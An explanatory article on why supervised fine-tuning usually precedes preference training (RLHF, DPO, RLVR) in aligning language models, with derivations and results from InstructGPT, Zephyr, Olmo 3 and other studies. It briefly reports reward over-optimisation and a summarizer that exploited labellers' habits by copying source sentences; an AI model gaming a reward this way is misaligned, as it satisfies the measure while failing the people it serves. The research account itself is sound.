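# Why the order of supervised and preference training matters for aligning language models

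## What are the two stages, and how did their order become standard?

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of documents to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The resulting base model can write fluent prose and code, but it does not consistently answer the person who types into it. Developers usually turn it into an assistant in two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to imitate example answers. In preference training, also called preference optimization, they collect judgements about which of two or more answers is better and train the model to produce more answers like the better ones. SFT normally comes first. This order matters for alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers and users intend, because the supervised model usually writes the answers being compared, and a judge can only choose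 among those answers.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues text. On a web page, a question may be followed by an answer or by another question, and the model produces whichever continuation its training made more likely. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post that announced its InstructGPT models, shows this with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, the base model, continued with similar requests to explain the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after both stages of training, began its reply with "People went to the moon".

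GPT-3's continuation is a reasonable prediction because the prompt looks like a line from a list of exercises, so more exercises would plausibly follow. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, used the same example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) to distinguish predicting the next word from doing the task a user wants.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A demonstration is a prompt $x$ paired with an answer $y$ that the model should imitate. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions; here the policy is the language model itself. SFT adjusts the weights to minimise the negative log-probability of the demonstrations:

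$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}$ is the set of demonstrations and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The second form holds because a model generates one token at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $y_t$, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it, $y_{<t}$. Suppose a demonstration has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The answer has a probability of 0.01 and a loss of about 4.6. If training raises each token's probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.3.

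Pretraining and SFT use the same loss, but SFT applies it to text in which a request is usually followed by a response. The loss includes no examples of bad answers and doesn't measure how bad a departure from the demonstration is. It can penalize an invented fact as little as an unusual synonym. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* when they argued for a further stage of training.

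### Preference pairs and the reward model

The further stage needs a different kind of data. A preference pair consists of one prompt $x$ and two answers, a chosen one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). To learn from such pairs, developers need an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between their scores:

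$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

$s_1 = r^*(x,y_1)$ and $s_2 = r^*(x,y_2)$ are the hidden scores of the two answers, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

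Nobody can observe the hidden scores, so developers train a reward model $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, to estimate them. They typically take the SFT model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs. The loss falls as the reward model scores chosen answers further above rejected ones. Only gaps count, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind InstructGPT, fixed the zero point by setting the average score of their human-written demonstrations to 0.

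A reward model's scores are a noisy measure of human preferences. In that project, the people who supplied the training judgements agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on judgements from some of these people predicted that group's choices with 72% accuracy and those of people outside the group with about 70%.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

With a reward model in hand, developers can train the language model on its own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective has two parts:

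$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the trained model's answers. The other term, the KL penalty, is the coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference policy is a frozen model, usually the one that SFT produced. The divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers sampled from the trained model, and it is zero when the two models are identical. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy contributes a log-ratio of 2.3, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.23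 from its reward. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to its reference, while a $\beta$ of zero removes the penalty, so that training maximizes only the reward.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the language model from collapsing onto a single kind of high-scoring answer, and keeps its writing close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. They optimised the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update and trains an extra network, the value model, to predict how much reward to expect.

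### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is laborious. It keeps several models running at once and samples from one of them throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the separate reward model and the sampling. Their method, DPO, begins from a mathematical fact about the RLHF objective. If a policy $\pi$ is the best possible one for some reward $r$, then the reward follows from the policy:

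$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a normalising quantity that would be very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model compares two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the remaining expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss on the language model directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

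The fraction $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ compares an answer's probability under the current model with its probability under the reference policy. Training normally starts with the two models identical, so the fraction is 1 for both the chosen and the rejected answer, its logarithm is 0, and every pair has the same loss, $\log 2$ or about 0.69. The loss then falls as the chosen answer's fraction rises relative to the rejected answer's. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler version without that weighting and found that it could make the model's output degenerate.

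DPO has the same goal as RLHF and relies on the same assumption about how people choose, but it learns from a fixed set of answers. It still uses a reference policy, so it still needs a model from an earlier stage.

### Rewards from a checker

For some tasks a program can check the answer. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an openly documented training project, named this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR): the model earns reward only if a checker confirms that the answer is correct, for instance that a sum matches the known result. Many developers run it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to do without PPO's value model. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt and scores each against the others. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives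 the formula for a right-or-wrong checker, where the reward $R^i$ of answer $i$ is 1 or 0:

$$\hat{A}^i = \frac{R^i - \operatorname{mean}(R^1,\dots,R^G)}{\operatorname{std}(R^1,\dots,R^G)}$$

$\hat{A}^i$ is the answer's advantage, and "std" is the standard deviation within the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If two answers are correct in a group of eight, the size that *WildTrace* (2026) uses in retraining an open model, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward gives the update no direction. GRPO can also include a KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that standard implementations of GRPO put this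 penalty in the loss, while PPO as used in RLHF usually subtracts it from the reward.

### How the order arose

Stiennon and colleagues adapted a method that Ziegler and colleagues had published in 2019 and applied it to a single task, summarising Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on 123,169 posts to predict the summaries that the posters had written. They then repeated a cycle in which they sampled summaries from several sources, including the current model and the supervised one, asked people to pick the better of two, trained a reward model on the choices, and optimised the language model against it with PPO. They gathered almost 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times the size. Length explained part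 of such gaps, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, it explained about a third of the difference.

Ouyang and colleagues took the method from one task to the whole range of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending. Their description of it in three steps is the one that most later work follows:

1. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
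2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt, and the team trained a reward model on every pair that the rankings implied.
3. The team trained the supervised model with PPO to score highly on the reward model, under a KL penalty for leaving the supervised model's distribution.

The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, the rankings 33,000 and the reinforcement learning 31,000. Some of the reasons for the sequence were practical. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to the ordinary GPT-3 because it handled them badly, so the contractors had to write the first prompts themselves. OpenAI then put a model trained only on demonstrations on its public test page, and the requests people typed there became the main source of prompts from then on. The team added the KL penalty for a more principled reason, to limit over-optimisation, in which a model finds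 answers that score well with the reward model but don't satisfy the people whose preferences it represents. The team could repeat the ranking and reinforcement steps with answers from the newest model, but most of the comparisons came from supervised models.

Each stage improved the model's ratings from contractors. They rated plain GPT-3 lowest, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt higher, the supervised model higher again, and the models with reinforcement learning highest. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model, at 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt in 71%. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. Both stages used much less computing than pretraining. In the conference version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the supervised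 stage, 60 for the reinforcement stage, and 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

These results are weaker evidence about order than they appear, because every reinforcement-learning model in the comparison started from a supervised model rather than directly from GPT-3. The study supports adding preference training to supervised training, but it doesn't show how much of the final quality depended on doing supervised training first, or on doing it at all.

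DPO could have loosened the sequence, since it dispensed with two of the pipeline's working parts. Rafailov and colleagues kept the supervised stage anyway. They recommended using the SFT model as the reference policy whenever one is available, and they addressed the common case in which it is not. Many people want to train on a public set of preference pairs without having the model that wrote the answers. For them the advice is to run SFT on the chosen answers first:

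$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

This is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, using the chosen answers as demonstrations. It is meant to bring the reference policy closer to the unavailable model that produced the data. By 2024, Lambert and colleagues could call instruction tuning followed by preference tuning a "standard recipe", and they credited InstructGPT as one of the models that pioneered it.

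### Three jobs for one model

The supervised model serves three purposes in this pipeline, and much of the later debate about order depends on which of them an experiment changes.

PPO or DPO starts from the weights of the supervised model, and the reward model usually does too. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only answers that the model samples, so early in training, the supervised model determines which answers can be reinforced.

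The supervised model is both the starting point for preference training and the reference policy. A frozen copy stays in memory during training, and the KL penalty or the probability ratios in DPO measure how far the trained version has moved from it. A developer could use a different model as the reference, but in practice the same model nearly always serves as both.

The supervised model also writes the answers that people compare. If the base model had written them in the moon-landing example, a contractor might have had to choose between two lists of further requests, and the choice would have shown little about how to explain a moon landing. A supervised model's answers are mostly attempts at the task, so a ranking can identify the better attempt. The reward model then learns to score text of that kind, which is one reason to keep the preference-trained model close to the supervised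 one.

Supplying the answers to be compared has proved the easiest of these jobs to give to other models. Lambert and colleagues built part of their preference data by comparing their own SFT model's answers with answers from other models. In Olmo 3, the successor project, some of the pairs contain no answer from the model being trained. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the developers took chosen answers from Qwen3-32B, a fairly large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model in the same family. Both projects still start DPO from the SFT model.

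### The order in current use

In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert listed three methods for turning a base model into a useful one: SFT, preference tuning and RLVR. He added that modern projects often go through many rounds. Not every developer uses all three methods. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes nine passes over the supervised data and then 200 steps of RLVR, with no preference stage in between. *Limite 1B* (2026) also starts with imitation, in this case of another model's outputs (distillation), then uses DPO, and then alternates reinforcement learning with short supervised stages.

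*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public record of the standard order, and it was published with the data and intermediate models. The project, led by the Allen Institute for AI, trains its base models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. InstructGPT had more prompts for comparison than for demonstration, but the proportions have changed a great deal since then. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 procedure up to the reinforcement stage, lists 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

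After each training stage, Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The last column shows a later release, Olmo 3.1, for which they extended RLVR from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
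| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (harder precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Ettinger and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across the three stages, which is true for mathematics and safety and nearly true for programming. Instruction following fell slightly after DPO and recovered only when RLVR rewarded it. The chat score rose by almost ten points with DPO, but the longer reinforcement run erased the entire gain.

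The supervised model was already strong on most of these tests, so the later stages had good answers to work with. The team also tried skipping DPO, the middle stage, and found that RLVR brought larger improvements when it followed DPO than when it followed SFT directly. This finding concerns the order of the two later stages, not the placement of SFT before them.

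## What happens when the supervised stage is skipped?

Several groups have applied preference training directly to a base model and compared the result with a model that had SFT first, a comparison missing from the InstructGPT results. The model without SFT usually does worse and is sometimes useless as an assistant, but how much worse it does varies greatly with the task and the training method.

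The word "degenerate" covers several different faults in this work. In one experiment, the model copied sentences instead of summarizing them. In another, it answered a question correctly but did not stop writing. In a third, it repeated a line of arithmetic and never reached an answer.

### Summarizers that learned to copy

The earliest comparison comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which trained GPT-2 on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. For these, the team fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of books, before starting reinforcement learning. This was only loosely a supervised stage, since the model learned to continue books rather than answer requests. The fine-tuned model also served as the reference policy. The people comparing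 continuations judged only style, so the team relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model's continuations beat those from before reinforcement learning 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Nobody tried the style tasks without the BookCorpus step, so these results don't show whether it was necessary.

For the other two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and news articles, Ziegler and colleagues did run both versions. One reinforcement learning run started from pretrained GPT-2, and the other started from a GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Both used 60,000 human comparisons.

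When preference training started from the pretrained model, the resulting model copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, compared with 6% and 30% with a supervised start. In the paper's words, the model without the supervised start "degenerated to copying". Its text was fluent and mostly true, but it no longer put anything in its own words. The copying was still selective, as its summaries began with the first three words of the Reddit post 28% of the time overall, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or a filler such as "so".

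| | Reinforcement only | SFT only | SFT, then reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ROUGE, Reddit | 11.2 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Average ROUGE, news | 28.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| Accurate summaries, Reddit | 26 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries, news | 29 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The two models trained on human-written summaries scored higher on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. By this measure, skipping SFT made the summaries worse. But the labellers preferred the copying model to the one with both stages in 80% of comparisons on Reddit and 74% on news. They even preferred it to the human-written summaries, by 96% to 4% on Reddit.

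Ziegler and colleagues attribute the copying partly to how the labellers worked. The instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying. Copied sentences were usually true, whereas models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined unrelated facts. Labellers could also get through more comparisons by relying on a quick check for copying, a habit the team's quality control missed. The reward therefore favoured copying, and reinforcement learning from the pretrained model produced summaries that were almost entirely copied. The model with a supervised start copied much less, even though its labellers had the same habits. This is some evidence that the starting model affects how far training will exploit a flaw in the feedback, but only weak evidence that SFT produces a better summarizer, since the labellers liked its summaries less and Ziegler and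 colleagues found more errors in them.

### A chatbot that could not stop

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of skipping the supervised stage with DPO. They started from the base model Mistral 7B. For demonstrations, they used about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. They took preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. They compared four training recipes, with one pass over the data at each stage.

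| Training | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | AlpacaEval (% of wins) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| SFT, then SFT on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.54 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 |

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's replies to a question and a follow-up. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares the model's answer with one from an older OpenAI model. Tunstall and colleagues concluded that without SFT, models "are not able to learn at all from feedback".

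The sample output from Tunstall and colleagues suggests a narrower problem. One question asks what position a runner holds after overtaking the second person in a race. The DPO-only model correctly replied that the runner is now second, then repeatedly printed the markers that separate the speakers in a chat. The model with both stages gave the same answer word for word and stopped. On the follow-up question, the DPO-only model got the answer wrong and also failed to stop. Tunstall and colleagues attribute the low scores to a failure to learn the chat template, which uses these markers to show whose turn it is. A likely reason is that both answers in a preference pair end properly, so comparing them teaches a model little about how to end an answer, which it can learn from a demonstration.

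The comparison is also uneven. The DPO-only model was not trained on the 200,000 dialogues, so it had less data overall, and no run applied SFT to a base model using the UltraFeedback answers alone. The peak learning rate for DPO was one fortieth of the rate for SFT, which suits a model that needs refining but may be too low to teach a base model a new format. SFT accounts for almost all of the AlpacaEval gap anyway, since adding DPO after it raised the score by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error.

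Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, used the same base model and the same two sources of data to test whether the problem was peculiar to DPO. They added three related methods. IPO changes DPO's loss to reduce overfitting. KTO does without pairs and learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. CPO drops the reference policy and adds a term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

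Without SFT, DPO and IPO scored worse on MT-Bench than a model with SFT alone, while KTO and CPO did about as well as they did with SFT. Saeidi and colleagues take this to mean that neither KTO nor CPO needs the supervised stage. However, the last term in CPO's formula is the SFT loss on the chosen answers, so CPO includes supervised training and does it at the same time as the preference training. KTO has no such term, so it is the only one of the four that did about as well without any supervised training, though skipping SFT did hurt its performance in mathematics in the next set of experiments.

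### How many demonstrations are enough?

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how a developer with a budget for a fixed number of training examples should divide them between demonstrations for SFT and preference pairs. In over 1,000 training runs, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they varied the total from 100 to 20,000 examples and gave SFT 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of it. They did this separately for four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies, following precise instructions, and solving school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Each comparison holds the number of examples constant, which avoids the imbalance in the Zephyr experiment.

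Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, a larger share of preference data worked better, but performance fell when SFT was dropped entirely. On summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter given to SFT matched 20,000 with three quarters given to SFT. Preference training alone brought little or no improvement on any task in the 1B and 3B Llama models. The 8B model improved at summarizing and following instructions once it had enough preference pairs, but improved only modestly in mathematics.

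Raghavendra and colleagues then fixed the budget at 10,000 examples and reduced the SFT share to 10%, 1% and 0%. Giving SFT less than a tenth of the budget raised GSM8K performance by 15 to 20% over preference training alone. Instruction following also improved, but more gradually. KTO showed the same pattern as DPO. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem, in which preference training begins from a model that rarely produces the desired kind of answer.

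To see what was going wrong in mathematics, the researchers read 50 answers to GSM8K problems by hand. They checked each answer for a correct result, step-by-step reasoning, and the layout requested in the instructions, which was numbered steps and a final line with only the number. The base model often ignored the instructions and replied with a word or a phrase. After DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, it attempted steps more often, but it did not learn the layout and its accuracy barely changed. After supervised training on 1,000 demonstrations and then DPO on 9,000 pairs, it used the layout and solved many more problems.

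One of the problems concerns a pair of boots that costs \$5 more than two pairs of heels combined. One pair of heels costs \$33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost \$104.

- The base model replied that the boots cost \$200, with no working.
- After 1,000 demonstrations, the model worked out that the heels cost \$99 together, then subtracted the five dollars instead of adding them.
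- After 10,000 preference pairs and no demonstrations, it began a numbered list, went wrong almost at once, and wrote the same line about "38 + 0" five times.
- After 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 pairs, it gave the right steps and the right answer.

A single problem is weak evidence, but the average answer lengths fit a similar pattern. The base model's answers averaged 289 characters and the training answers 457. The model trained with DPO alone averaged 568 characters, much of it rambling, while the model trained with both stages averaged 446. A degenerate answer in this study is therefore one that looks like reasoning but makes no progress toward a solution.

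The preference data did contain information about layout, because GPT-4o graded the candidate answers from 1 to 5 and gave a 5 only to correct solutions in the exact format. But the candidates came from a Llama model that had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, so both answers in many pairs probably used the numbered steps. Preference training relies on the differences between two answers, so it teaches a model little about what they share. This could also explain the missing chat markers in Zephyr.

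Raghavendra and colleagues give a different explanation. Step-by-step solutions are very different from what the base model usually writes, and DPO tends to penalize moves away from the reference policy. To test this, they ran DPO from the base model with β, the strength of that penalty, set below its usual value of 0.1. Mathematics scores rose slightly. This supports their explanation, but the small gain suggests that weakening the penalty is no substitute for training on demonstrations.

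With GPT-4o as the writer and judge, a mathematics demonstration cost \$0.0023 and a preference judgement \$0.0011. Counting examples equally ignores this difference, so the team repeated the analysis with price ratios from ten to one in one direction to five to one in the other. Under most of these ratios, the best plan was still a small supervised stage followed by mostly preference data. The evidence is limited to small models trained with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, and to preference runs that learned from a fixed set of answers. In mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

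### Reinforcement learning does better from a base model

A model trained with reinforcement learning gets feedback on its own answers, including the mistakes it actually makes, such as failing to stop. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested this training with and without SFT on ordinary requests, where no program can check the answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO and a reward model, using about 7,500 prompts from real users. Some runs began with SFT on 6,000 prompts with answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Others started directly from the base model, with only a fixed introduction describing the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

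The table gives average scores on three chat benchmarks for the models that answer without reasoning first. An average can be negative because one benchmark runs from −100 to 100.

| | Base model | Reinforcement only | SFT only | SFT, then reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −28.4 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −19.8 | 23.5 | 12.0 | 31.0 |

Reinforcement learning alone greatly improved both base models, and they scored higher than with SFT alone. This contradicts the general form of the claim in *Zephyr* that a model cannot learn from feedback without SFT. But starting with SFT still added 22 points for Llama and between 7 and 8 for Qwen. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained versions that write out their reasoning before they answer, following DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without demonstrations. These versions scored higher, but skipping SFT lowered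 their scores by similar amounts, almost 20 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen.

The two base models may differ because, as Bhaskar and colleagues suspect, Qwen's developers had already tuned it more heavily for this kind of benchmark, which would leave less for a supervised stage to add. The skill being tested also matters. On a creative writing test, Llama scored 47.5 with reinforcement learning alone, 75.2 with SFT alone and 84.2 with both. Part of SFT's advantage may come from the quality of Gemini's writing rather than from imitation itself, because the demonstrations let an 8-billion-parameter model copy a much stronger one.

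Bhaskar and colleagues also found that training from the base model with PPO or DPO was ineffective compared with GRPO. Their version of DPO used pairs sampled from the model being trained instead of another model's answers, so using the model's own text does not seem to be enough for DPO to solve the cold start.

### Where skipping SFT cost little

The smallest drop in accuracy from skipping SFT occurred in a very small model. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. SFT alone reached an accuracy of 89.87%, DPO alone 89.46%, and nine passes of SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

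Feng and Yang suggest that DPO did well without SFT because the preference signal closely resembled the supervised one. The right label served as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. The resemblance is in fact nearly complete, because their loss leaves out the reference policy that standard DPO includes:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x))\big)$$

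With only two possible labels, the probability of the right label is $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is its log-probability minus that of the wrong label. The SFT loss is then $-\log \sigma(z)$, and this version of DPO minimises $-\log \sigma(\beta z)$. The two differ only in the factor β, which Feng and Yang set to 0.2, so their DPO-only model effectively had supervised training. The result is therefore weak evidence about open-ended answers, where making one answer more likely relative to another does not necessarily raise its own probability. Feng and Yang also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, but there they tried DPO only after SFT.

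Skipping SFT also did no harm on some tests of knowledge. In the experiments of Saeidi and colleagues, models that went straight from pretraining to preference training scored between 62.3 and 63.1 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while those with SFT first scored between 59.1 and 59.9. Commonsense and logical reasoning changed very little. Multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can hold a conversation or finish its turn, so a model can do well on them and still do poorly on MT-Bench. The difference in MMLU scores also hints that supervised training can have drawbacks.

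Many developers skip their own SFT and start with a model that someone else has already tuned to follow instructions. The practitioners' guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this for reinforcement learning as long as the model's attempts at the task are already varied and well-formed, and include both right and wrong answers. It advises doing SFT first if the attempts are too poor to grade, for example because the task uses an unfamiliar format for calling tools.

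Even a competent model may need SFT before DPO when the answers it trains on come from other models. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) tried to make Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that already followed instructions, safer in six languages without making it less useful. When they applied DPO directly, the new model beat the original in only 48% of comparisons on general requests. When they first ran SFT on the preferred answers, as Rafailov and colleagues advise for data from elsewhere, it won 71%.

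Unusually, this experiment measured harm as well as quality. GPT-4 judged 31% of the original model's answers to adversarial prompts harmful, compared with 22% after DPO alone and 14% after SFT and DPO. Human judges were stricter but ranked the models in the same order. Most of the benefit came from the extra SFT stage. SFT alone cut the harmful share to 11%, and the resulting model won 67% of the general comparisons. Adding DPO made the model a little more useful but slightly less safe.

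## Why does preference training depend on the model it starts from?

The starting model limits what preference training can achieve. Under RLHF's KL-penalised objective, even a perfect optimiser would only reweight the answers that the starting model, used as the reference policy, can already give. In practice, the optimiser also has to sample a good answer before it can reinforce it.

### Perfect training reweights the reference policy

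For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the policy that maximises it, multiply each answer's reference probability by an exponential function of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

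Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$, the relation behind DPO. If this expression replaces the reward in the objective, the reference policy cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy, so only the KL divergence affects which policy is best. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. An answer that the reference policy never gives also has zero probability under $\pi^*$, however high its reward.

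Language models seldom give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so it matters how small the probability is. Take a prompt with only two kinds of answer, good and bad, where every good answer scores $\Delta$ more than every bad one. If the reference policy gives a good answer with probability $p$, the optimum gives one with probability $p^*$, where

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

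With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, perfect training multiplies the odds of a good answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that starts out giving a good answer one time in a million will still give one only about 2% of the time after perfect training. If SFT first raises the rate to one in a thousand, perfect training brings it to about 96%. The table shows $p^*$ for three starting points and three values of β.

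| Good answers under the reference | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12.9% | 95.7% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 94.3% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

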